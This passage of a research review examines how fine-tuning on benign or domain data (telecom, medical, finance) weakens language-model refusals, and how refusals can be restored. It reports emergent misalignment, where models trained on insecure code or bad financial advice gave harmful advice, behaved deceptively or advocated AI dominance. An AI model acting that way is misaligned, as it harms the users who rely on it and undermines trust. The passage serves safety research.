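Next they fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and removed the part of the update along the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics. A third test compared the updates. In the aligned models, the main directions of the harmful update overlapped most with those of the mathematics update, and less with those of the original alignment. The directions that matter for safety seem to matter for learning in general. The pattern also held for models whose only safety training was DPO.

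Guo and colleagues cite an earlier version of Ponkshe and colleagues' paper among works showing that safety occupies a low-dimensional subspace, although that paper concludes almost the opposite. The measurements are easier to reconcile, because refusals can be highly sensitive to a few directions even if mathematics depends on the same ones. The Fisher figures measure how concentrated that sensitivity is, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the directions are specific to safety. If refusals and other abilities share directions, that would help explain why harmless updates affect refusals.

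*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 20 directions carried 92% of the squared size of the gradient from a single refusal. Some of this concentration is a mathematical consequence of using one example, which can contribute at most one direction per token to the gradient of a weight matrix. The result also doesn't show that other kinds of training leave the weights unchanged along those 20 directions.

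The accounts do conflict over what a defence could achieve. If safety shares its directions with useful learning, blocking updates along them will also block some of the learning. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that even if harmless updates start out at right angles to the sensitive directions, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can still bend the path towards them. Under their conditions, the drift grows at least as fast as the square of training time t. Since the damage grows with the square of the drift, it grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training.

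This would defeat a defence that checks only the first update. It explains the ordinary case less convincingly, because refusals often weaken within the first 10 or 25 updates and then more slowly, which suggests that the updates affect them from the start. The comparison is rough, because the theorem concerns a KL divergence and the experiments counted unsafe answers.

### Harmful requests remain recognisable

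A fine-tuned model might comply more often because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on the internal states of each original chat model and applying it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They read the states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the response begins.

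At the end of the request, the classifier still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. But just before the response, the distance between the two groups had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in versions where refusal had survived.

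The bank-robbery request scored 1.02 in the original Llama model just before the response, on a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one. Training on Alpaca, which had ended the refusal, lowered the score to 0.52, while training on mathematics problems left it at 1.01.

Some change just before the response is normal, because the model computes the first token of its response there and all fine-tuning affects that computation. A classifier for the length of the request, which has nothing to do with harm, also lost accuracy there, but its loss tracked the loss of refusals much less closely. The near-perfect separation at the request depends partly on the test data. On requests from unfamiliar sources, versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the request and 46% just before the response.

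These results are consistent with Guo and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm largely intact and disturbs its link to the response, but they differ on where the disturbance occurs. The versions that lost refusals began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, and in five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point, so the disturbance starts well before the last layer. Neither the classifier nor the distances establish that the disturbance causes the compliance.

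Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping directions. This appears to contradict the classifier's success, but a classifier can still separate groups that overlap in this way. For example, two crowds can both stretch mainly from east to west while one stands entirely north of the other. The two studies also read the internal state at different tokens.

### Bringing refusals back

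Restoring refusals takes little training, as we would expect if fine-tuning leaves most of the refusal machinery in place. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. This repair did not restore general ability. The Llama version with the most safety training scored 27.6% on MMLU before it and 28.1% after.

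Zhang and colleagues restored safety by training on a single example, a refusal to explain how to bypass security checks. They selected it from 256 candidates and trained on it for 10 epochs. After training on SAMSum, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate (ASR) of 30.9%. The one example lowered it to 0% and left the model's summarisation score unchanged. It worked equally well after training on 100 openly harmful answers, which had raised the ASR to 95.5%. For Mistral-7B, the ASR after SAMSum training fell from 45.2% to 18.5%, below the model's original 23.6%.

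Recovery may be fast because the example reconnects a surviving ability to recognise harm with refusal, or because it teaches the model a new, cruder tendency to refuse anything suspicious. The repaired models still did well on summaries, database queries, mathematics and general questions, so they don't refuse everything. But those tests don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a model with the cruder tendency would refuse.

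Guo and colleagues offer another argument that safety knowledge survives fine-tuning. Forcing the response to begin with "I'm sorry" cut the ASR of one fine-tuned Llama version from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training, and they reason that a fixed opening can't have added the knowledge. But a refusal opening had much the same effect on base models that had never had safety training. The experiment therefore confirms how much the response depends on its first tokens, but provides little evidence about what survives of the safety training itself.

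The classifier results are better evidence because they compare the same internal distinction before and after fine-tuning. Together with the quick recovery, they make it likely that harmless fine-tuning usually overrides refusal and seldom erases the distinction between harmful and harmless requests that refusal relies on. The likelihood loss permits this because, on domain data, it rewards neither removing that distinction nor keeping the model's responses dependent on it.

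## What happens in medicine, telecom and other specialised domains

Researchers have mostly studied the loss of refusals in models fine-tuned on general instructions and school mathematics. Specialist datasets have features that could make the loss worse. Djuhera and colleagues point out that telecom material is full of tables, lists and formulas. Earlier work by He and colleagues found that training on lists and mathematics can move a model's weights in directions similar to those produced by harmful examples. Specialist datasets also contain almost no refusals that could offset this effect.

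Legitimate specialist questions can sound dangerous. An anaesthetist needs to know which drugs make a person unconscious and how fast, and a network engineer needs to know how attackers get past authentication. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Llama Guard on 1,000 harmless clinical questions. It blocked 74 of them, or 64 according to the paper's appendix, including one about drugs for breathing distress in palliative care. If an aligned chat model makes similar mistakes, fine-tuning it on a medical dataset trains it to answer questions it used to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that such training can also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests.

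### Fine-tuning on telecom questions

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models on three sets of telecom questions and answers: TeleData with 600,000 examples, TeleQnA with 8,000 and TSpecLLM with 80. They kept a fifth of each set for testing. To measure safety, they used DirectHarm4, HEx-PHI and a new test called TeleHarm, for which telecom experts curated 125 harmful requests about radio equipment, authentication, core networks, infrastructure and privacy. The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe:

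| Model and test | Before | TeleData | TeleQnA | TSpecLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, TeleHarm | 2.3 | 28.0 | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, DirectHarm4 | 5.0 | 36.7 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, HEx-PHI | 2.0 | 20.1 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TeleHarm | 5.5 | 22.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DirectHarm4 | 11.3 | 27.0 | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HEx-PHI | 7.9 | 14.1 | 11.8 | 10.7 |
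| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, TeleHarm | 7.0 | 26.0 | 14.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, DirectHarm4 | 18.2 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 26.6 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, HEx-PHI | 11.5 | 26.3 | 15.8 | 16.1 |

The share of unsafe responses rose in all 27 comparisons. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on TeleData raised its unsafe responses to the 125 TeleHarm requests from about 3 to 35. The models also learned the subject. Llama-2's accuracy on held-out TeleData questions rose from 29.0% to 38.7%.

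The paper is inconsistent about Llama-2's starting scores. Its text and main results table give 5.0% for DirectHarm4 and 2.0% for HEx-PHI, but another table swaps the two numbers. The conclusion holds either way, because the HEx-PHI score rises by at least 15 points after training on TeleData.

The smallest dataset did about as much damage as one a hundred times its size. At the study's batch size of 32 and its epoch counts, training takes about 10 updates on TSpecLLM, 1,000 on TeleQnA and 30,000 on TeleData. Training on TSpecLLM raised Llama-2's rate on TeleHarm from 2.3% to 14.0%, while training on TeleQnA raised it to 10.5%. The gap between those results may be noise, since the study reports a single figure per setting and Cao and colleagues found that the seed alone shifted similar rates by a median of 5 points. But the early damage fits what Qi, Panda and colleagues saw with chat summaries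 and database queries, where most of the rise came within 10 updates. TeleData did more harm than either smaller set, though the study can't show how much of that came from its size and how much from its content.

Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the format of the data is enough to cause the damage, but none of their experiments tests this, because they never change the format while keeping the content the same. He and colleagues did so when they rewrote Alpaca answers as lists.

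They also compared the fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models' token predictions with the base model's on harmful telecom requests. As in other aligned models, the predictions differed mainly in the first few tokens. The difference was largest for the TSpecLLM version and smallest for the TeleData version, so longer training seems to have removed more of the change that safety training had made to the start of the response.

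#### Telecom models that never learned to refuse

Llama-3-8B-Tele-it and Gemma-2B-Tele-it had the highest rates of unsafe responses in the study. They are the two public models with continued pretraining on telecom documents and no safety examples in their instruction data. The Llama model gave unsafe responses to 73.0% of the HEx-PHI prompts and 43.8% of the TeleHarm prompts, and the Gemma model to 88.5% and 50.0%.

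The paper compares the HEx-PHI results with "original" scores of 6.9% and 3.0%. Those scores are far too low for base models and appear to come from the official chat versions. Since Djuhera and colleagues define continued pretraining as starting from a base model, the 3.0% and 88.5% scores come from a model that received safety training and one that didn't, so the gap between them shouldn't count as lost safety.

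#### Recovery with refusals in the data

The same team repeated the fine-tuning with general-purpose safety examples added, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. They added 2,500 to TeleData, 1,000 to TeleQnA and 10 to TSpecLLM. For Llama-2 on TeleData, the share of unsafe responses on TeleHarm fell from 28.0% to 5.5% and accuracy stayed at 38.7%, though the safety examples made up only about half a percent of the training data. With TSpecLLM, the 10 refusals lowered the unsafe share from 14.0% to 4.5%, and accuracy dropped by 0.3 points.

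Recovery on TeleHarm was nearly complete, but every fine-tuned model still scored slightly worse than its original. Adding refusals of telecom requests did not notably improve the results further, which suggests that a model can apply refusals learned from general requests to a specialist subject. The study did not test whether the repaired models also refuse legitimate questions about network security, which would be the most likely side effect.

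The same kind of safety data helped the two models that had never learned to refuse. One more epoch of instruction tuning, with 2,500 safety examples included, cut Gemma's rate of harmful responses on HEx-PHI from 88.5% to 11.4%.

Djuhera and colleagues also tried two repairs that work on the weights after fine-tuning. Both compute V, the difference between the aligned and base weights of a layer, and measure how well the layer's LoRA update ΔW fits it:

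fit = cosine similarity of ΔW and CΔW, where C = VVᵀ ÷ ‖V‖

If the fit is below a chosen threshold, SafeLoRA replaces the update with its projection, CΔW. SafeMERGE instead averages the update with one from a copy of the model trained only on safety examples. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on TeleData, SafeLoRA brought the TeleHarm rate to 6.5% and SafeMERGE brought it to 3.5%.

SafeLoRA gave the lowest accuracy of the three repairs in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, scoring 0.6 to 2.5 points below plain fine-tuning. This roughly fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that the directions that matter for safety also matter for other learning. But the losses are small, and the team picked the thresholds that gave the best balance of safety and accuracy.

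### Medical models and dangerous medical questions

Li and colleagues built MedHarm, a test of 1,100 harmful medical queries in 10 categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to a fetus. About 40% of the queries use a professional pretext, such as needing the answer for a toxicology report. GPT-5-mini served as the judge and marked a response as unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content. Its labels matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 200 queries.

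The study's main example of damage is Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a medical model that gave unsafe responses to 61.2% of the queries, compared with 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's aligned model. Most of UltraMedical's unsafe responses were detailed enough to act on. Another medical model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned, gave unsafe responses to only 4.8% of the queries.

Li and colleagues infer from this contrast that the loss of safety depends on the SFT objective as well as the data. Their study provides no evidence about the objective, because it compares finished models that differ in data, amount of training and perhaps starting point.

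#### Which checkpoint each model started from

Like telecom models, medical models can start from either a base model or an aligned one. The table shows the starting checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) that Li and colleagues list for the Llama 3 and 3.1 models, with the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 for comparison:

| Model | Listed starting checkpoint | Unsafe responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
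| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base model) | 59.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% |
| FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-SFT (general chat) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.8% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B (medical) | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.2% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | Llama-3-8B | 61.8% |
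| JSL-MedLlama-3-8B (medical) | Llama-3-8B | 62.7% |

Apart from UltraMedical, the models that started from the aligned version stayed below 5%, and those that started from a base model ranged from 24% to 63%. UltraMedical scored almost the same as the Llama 3.1 base model.

Tsinghua C3I Lab's documents conflict on whether *Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical* was trained from the base or the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model card describes it as building on "Meta's Llama-3.1-8B", the name of the base model, but the metadata in a mirrored copy of the card name the Instruct version. The card's phrase could refer loosely to the model family. However, the lab uses the same wording for the earlier Llama 3 version, which Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) state in *UltraMedical* that they trained from the base model.

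The score doesn't show whether the model started from the base or the aligned version either. It would be about 60% if the model started from the base version and never learned to refuse, or if it started from the aligned version and lost nearly all its refusals. Such a loss is possible, since Guo and colleagues saw unsafe rates above 70% after full fine-tuning of the aligned Llama 3.1 model on as few as 100 harmless examples.

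Even if UltraMedical's starting point were certain, the rise from 1.6% to 61.2% would be poor evidence of what likelihood training on harmless medical data does to an aligned model. According to Tsinghua C3I Lab, UltraMedical's training combined SFT with preference learning methods such as DPO. For the Llama 3 version, Zhang and colleagues included a safety dataset, UltraSafety, in the preference data.

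The 4.8% model is a better case. Its name and the study's list both identify the Instruct version as its starting point. Featherless' *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned-merged* (2026), a hosting company's page for a merged version, reports that the developers used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision. The number of unsafe responses rose from about 18 to 53 out of 1,100. FuseChat, which started from the same checkpoint and trained on general conversation, ended at nearly the same rate. In this small comparison, training on medical data increased unsafe responses about as much as training on ordinary chat data.

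Whether Aloe-Beta looks safer or less safe after SFT depends on which model it is compared with. Li and colleagues present it as the one model that SFT made safer, because its rate fell to 23.9% from the base model's 59.7%. They credit the safety examples in its training data, which is plausible. But the rate for Meta's aligned model is 1.6%, so a hospital choosing between the two would find Aloe-Beta less safe by this measure.

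Even the aligned models are less safe when harmful queries use the same words as medical teaching. The hardest category for several models was anaesthesia for illegal organ harvesting. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 11.8% of those queries, and UltraMedical to 92.7%.

#### Commands to a hospital robot

UltraMedical looks better in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026). Nakao and Takemoto gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated robot in a patient's room, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. The models could refuse or reply with commands built from 11 robot skills. A judge model then counted violations of the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

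The study paired each of its 14 medical models with a general-purpose counterpart. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower on average, but only 7 of the 14 improved, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while OpenBioLLM, the Aloe models and Meditron3 did worse.

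The two studies agree on OpenBioLLM and Aloe when these are compared with the official aligned models. They disagree on UltraMedical, most likely because its aligned counterpart was much safer on one test than on the other. On MedHarm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was unsafe only 1.6% of the time, so a medical version could hardly do better and could easily do much worse. On the robot commands, all 17 models in the Llama family had violation rates above 60%, so a medical version could improve on its counterpart and still obey most harmful instructions.

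The form of the output may also matter. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier findings that models which refuse in ordinary text refuse less reliably when they have to produce structured commands. The refusals Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives in conversation may therefore be missing from the robot task even before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning would have none to remove. This is a guess, because neither study ran UltraMedical on the other's task.

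Comparing the pairs also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the general-purpose model in a pair may not be the checkpoint that was fine-tuned. LiGHT's *Llama-3.1-Meditron3-8B* describes Meditron3 as trained on a Llama 3.1 "base model", which could mean either the version without alignment or the model the developers started from.

### Small models in healthcare, law and finance

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, avoids the problem of unknown checkpoints by fine-tuning known chat models and testing each before and after. The study used QLoRA with three seeds per setting and put 200 plainly worded harmful requests to each model. It counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success for the attack. The table shows the attack success rates for unaltered domain data:

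| Model | Before | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TinyLlama refused nothing before fine-tuning, so its refusals couldn't decrease. The other two models became slightly less safe in every domain, but the only change of more than 5 points was Gemma's after fine-tuning on healthcare data. These changes are much smaller than those the telecom models showed on TeleData. The studies differ in models, data, tests and scoring, so we can't conclude from this difference that telecom is the riskier subject.

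The first version of this study reported that legal training raised Llama 3.2's compliance rate from 13.0% to 70.2%. The fine-tuned model was still refusing, but it wrote "I can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the scoring program didn't recognise. After Paramkusham corrected for this, the rise was from 8.5% to 10.2%. Fine-tuning changes a model's style as well as its behaviour, so a phrase-matching judge can misclassify responses even when the comparison uses the same model, prompts and judge throughout.

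Changes in factual accuracy did not track changes in refusals. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gemma lost 6 to 7 points after healthcare or finance training. Llama gained about 2 points after legal or finance training, although it refused slightly less often.

#### General tests can miss domain failures

A fine-tuned model may still refuse obviously harmful requests but comply with harmful requests from its own domain. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested public medical, legal and financial versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack success rate on 100 plain AdvBench prompts was 0% for all three. On harmful requests from their own domains, the rates were 28.8% for medicine, 17.0% for law and 8.5% for finance. A financial version of Gemma-2-9B had rates of 21% on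 AdvBench and 71.8% on the finance test.

These figures compare different tests of the same fine-tuned models, so they don't measure how much fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour. Some of the failures may predate fine-tuning, since Qi and colleagues had already noticed that aligned models of that generation complied with most requests for tailored legal and medical advice. Domain tests aren't always harder than general ones. The fine-tuned telecom models mostly gave fewer unsafe responses on TeleHarm than on DirectHarm4.

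### Domain data with wrong answers

All the damage described so far involves requests that a model should refuse. Errors in the domain data instead change the answers to innocent questions. The model learns whichever answer the dataset contains, as with the mistyped dose in the toy example. Data with these errors aren't harmless in the sense researchers use for fine-tuning, even if every question is innocent. Tests with harmful requests may not detect the errors, and mixing in refusals won't correct them.

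Developers can remove some errors before training. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate answers to multiple-choice medical questions, then filtered out those that didn't match the known correct choices. This check doesn't work for open-ended questions because they have no answer key.

To find out how much bad data a model can tolerate, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on finance, health, legal and coding answers. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which between 10% and 90% were wrong. For every domain except coding, they made separate sets with obvious and with subtle errors. Then they asked the models about 100 new questions from the same domain, along with questions on unrelated topics. These are the results for obvious errors:

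| Wrong training answers | Dangerous finance answers | Dangerous health answers | Harmful answers to unrelated questions after finance training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 72 | 71 | 22.5% |
| 75% | 51 | 51 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 0% |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The paper's text is inconsistent about the effects of training on data that is 10% to 25% wrong. It calls them insignificant in one place and reports a tenfold rise in dangerous output in another. The table supports the milder account for dangerous answers, but quality still fell. The judge rated 89 of the original GPT-4o's finance answers excellent, compared with only 16 from the model trained on 90% correct data.

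When half of the training data was wrong, only about a tenth of the model's answers were dangerous. Under maximum likelihood, about half should have been wrong, because the loss is lowest when a model reproduces the proportions in its data. The difference may be partly because the researchers always took the model's most probable next token. With that method, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4 always answers correctly. GPT-4o's earlier training presumably favoured the right answers, which would tip an even split towards them. Most chat products sample from the model's probabilities instead, so their users might see more errors than the researchers did.

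#### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

The last column of the table shows an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one narrow area leads to harmful or deceptive behaviour in others. Ouyang and colleagues describe the best-known case, from Betley and colleagues, in which models from the GPT-4 family were trained on insecure code presented with no warning to the user. On unrelated prompts, the models later advocated AI dominance, gave unsafe advice and behaved deceptively.

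The finance data led to more mundane harmful answers, but across just as broad a range of topics. After training on 90% wrong finance answers, GPT-4o recommended pouring water on burning oil and approved of scuba diving without training. When the errors in that 90% were subtle, 38.9% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful, compared with 22.5% when they were obvious. At 75% wrong data the order reversed, with 5.0% for subtle errors and 9.5% for obvious ones. The paper gives the same figures for its health models, probably because of a copying mistake, so the health figures can't confirm the finance result.

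Training on bad financial advice can lead a model to give bad advice on other topics for the same reason that refusals can disappear. The financial data contains no questions about kitchen fires, so the likelihood loss doesn't favour a model that gives bad advice only about money over one that gives bad advice about everything.

The kind of error in the data also seems to matter. Paramkusham trained a second set of small models on domain data with misleading statements added to about 60% of the prompts, while most of the target responses stayed correct. Neither refusals nor factual accuracy was consistently worse than with the original data. Misleading prompts with correct answers evidently do less damage than wrong answers, at least in models of this size.

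The results for code are the hardest to explain. Ouyang and colleagues found no harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on wrong code, even when 90% of it was wrong. They suggest that coding has little overlap with social behaviour, but that would also predict no effect in Betley and colleagues' experiments, which did find one. Perhaps models learn something from code that deceives the user that they don't learn from code that is merely faulty. But one of the GPT-4o models wrote a support-ticket program open to a well-known database attack, so it had learned to write insecure code too, and its answers to unrelated questions stayed harmless.

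## How much of the loss comes from the objective and how much from training settings

Each of these domain studies used its own learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, so some of the damage measured may come from those choices. Researchers disagree about how much. One group argues that SFT causes forgetting because its target responses come from outside the model, and that reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem. Another reports that SFT causes little forgetting when the settings are gentle. Most of their experiments measure general abilities, and refusals are either one test among several or not tested.

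### SFT against reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen chat models on three tasks: following formatting instructions (IFEval), answering MMLU questions, and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. For SFT, they used correct responses written by a larger Llama model. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. A correct response earned 1 and an incorrect one 0. They then tested each model on the tasks it hadn't trained on, plus a mathematics test and two safety tests. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points of accuracy:

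| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

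SFT forgot more in all six cases. On IFEval it also learned more, so the extra learning could have caused some of the forgetting. That can't explain the result on Countdown, where GRPO learned more than twice as much as SFT and forgot nothing.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found the same pattern when training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. The study ran dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs, so one badly chosen learning rate is a less likely explanation. None of its tests of earlier abilities measured refusals.

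### The puzzle about KL direction

These results are the opposite of what the KL divergences suggest. SFT minimises the forward divergence, which is mass-covering, while reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, which is mode-seeking. A model trained with SFT should therefore retain more of its old behaviour as it learns something new.

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in a toy problem where one bell curve stands for the old behaviour and another for the new task. They measured how much of each curve the model covered. When the model was itself a single bell curve, training with the reverse divergence lost more of the old curve than training with the forward divergence, as is usually expected. By the time the model had gained 0.9 of the new curve, it had lost 0.64 of the old one with the forward divergence and 0.70 with the reverse.

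The order of the two divergences flipped when the model had two bell curves, one covering the old behaviour and a spare one nearer the new task. Training with the forward divergence stretched the spare curve and then moved probability away from the old one to cover the target faster, so 0.12 of the old behaviour was lost. Training with the reverse divergence moved the spare curve to the target and left the old one almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like this two-curve model because it can already do many things. That's plausible, but a model's refusals and its medical answers may not behave like two separate curves on a line.

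### When likelihood training drains old behaviour

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into a theorem. The model's output is a mixture:

p(y) = β × old(y) + (1 − β) × new(y)

The weight β is the share of probability that the model gives to its old behaviour. Suppose the model has already learned both the old and new behaviour perfectly, so that training only has to set β, and suppose the data contain only new behaviour. The likelihood loss then rises steadily with β and is lowest at β = 0. If old and new outputs never coincide, the loss exceeds its minimum by −log(1 − β), which is 0.693 at β = 0.5 and 0.105 at β = 0.1. Minimising the loss therefore removes the old behaviour, even though the model had learned it perfectly, because any probability given to old outputs is unavailable for the data.

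This takes time, however. If gradient descent adjusts the log-odds of β, each update is proportional to β, so the updates shrink as the old behaviour fades. If training time is measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, β takes about 10 units to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and about 103 to fall from 0.5 to 0.01. In this model, the objective determines the value that β approaches, but how close it gets before training stops depends on the training settings.

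Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that minimising the reverse divergence keeps the old behaviour, but this is because the target in their reverse version is a mixture that already includes it. Their comparison therefore changes the target as well as the direction of the divergence. Maximum likelihood would also keep the old behaviour if the data included it. With 5% old examples, the best β is 0.05. If the target were the new behaviour alone, the reverse divergence would also be lowest at β = 0.

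When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, its target is the reference model reweighted by reward. But Chen and colleagues found about the same trade-off without that penalty in nearly every setting, so the theorem can't be the whole explanation.

The theorem also leaves out prompts. Refusing to help with a bomb and listing 5G frequency bands are answers to different questions, so raising the probability of one doesn't require lowering the probability of the other. The theorem applies to refusals only to the extent that shared weights make the model treat those questions alike, as the weight b did in the toy model of refusal.

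### Whose text the model trains on

Shenfeld and colleagues narrowed down the cause by changing one factor at a time. One of their methods samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and makes the rest more probable. Each update is an ordinary SFT update on text from the current model. This method behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a preference method, learned from wrong answers as GRPO does but took all its text from other sources, and it behaved much like SFT. So the protection seems to come from on-policy training, which means training on the model's own current output, and penalizing wrong answers seems to matter less.

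Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%, and both A and B are correct. If it trains only on its own correct answers, it moves towards giving A 83% of the time and B 17%. That distribution's divergence from the original is −log 0.6, or 0.51. If a human expert happened to write B in the training example, SFT moves the model towards giving B every time, a divergence of −log 0.1, or 2.30. Both solutions give only correct answers, but the second is much further from the original distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest correct solution even without a penalty for moving away from the original model.

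One experiment tested whether SFT could forget as little as reinforcement learning if its targets were chosen carefully. A small network had to identify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, and any odd digit for an odd one. SFT forgot more than reinforcement learning when trained on an arbitrary set of correct labels, but less when trained on the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions. Both SFT runs used the same likelihood loss, so the loss alone is unlikely to explain the forgetting.

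Nobody can calculate the closest correct targets as neatly for language models, so Chen and colleagues approximated them by having the model write the training responses and keeping only the correct ones. Forgetting was still severe when they collected these responses once, before training, but mild or absent when they collected new ones at the start of each epoch. This method would be hard to use for a telecom company whose examples contain facts the model doesn't know, because the model has to produce a correct answer before it can learn from one.

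Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting followed the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task's prompts. The fit was very good for the digits (R² = 0.96) and fair for language models (0.71). The distance the weights moved predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58 on the digits. Chen and colleagues report that the KL relationship doesn't always hold in their experiments, so I would treat it as a useful tendency rather than a law.

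### What gentler settings change

Joshi and colleagues reran several of these comparisons and found that much of the forgetting depended on the learning rate and batch size. In one, they used SFT to train Qwen2.5-7B on tool use for two epochs. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 64, the model scored 67.35% on the new task. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, it scored 1.03 points lower on that task but averaged 9.27 points higher on six tests of its earlier abilities, none of which measures safety.

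They also repeated experiments from Chen and colleagues, where the average does include two safety tests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| New task | Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain | Change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | SFT | 0.00005 | 128 | 9.3 | −33.0 |
| MMLU | SFT | 0.00001 | 16 | 12.1 | +0.6 |
| MMLU | GRPO | 0.000005 | 32 | 12.0 | −1.2 |
| IFEval | SFT | 0.00005 | 128 | 22.6 | −25.9 |
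| IFEval | SFT | 0.000005 | 32 | 18.2 | −1.6 |
| IFEval | GRPO | 0.000005 | 32 | 21.4 | −2.0 |

On MMLU, SFT with gentler training settings matched reinforcement learning on both learning and forgetting. On IFEval, it forgot about as little but learned less. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO still forgot less than SFT on both tasks. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and concluded that SFT couldn't then reach the same performance on the new task. The MMLU result is a counterexample.

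Gentler settings can reduce forgetting without reducing the total amount of training. In the MMLU comparison, both SFT runs lasted two epochs, so the run with batches of 16 made eight times as many updates as the run with batches of 128. It used a fifth of the learning rate, so its learning rate multiplied by its number of updates was 1.6 times larger, yet it showed no forgetting. Large individual updates seem to cause damage that many small ones don't. Joshi and colleagues don't explain why.

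#### What the average hides

In their main experiments, Joshi and colleagues chose the settings with the best sum of new-task gain and retained ability, averaged over nine categories. Two of these were WildJailbreak, which tests resistance to disguised harmful requests, and WildGuardTest, which tests refusal of harmful prompts. Higher scores are better in this table:

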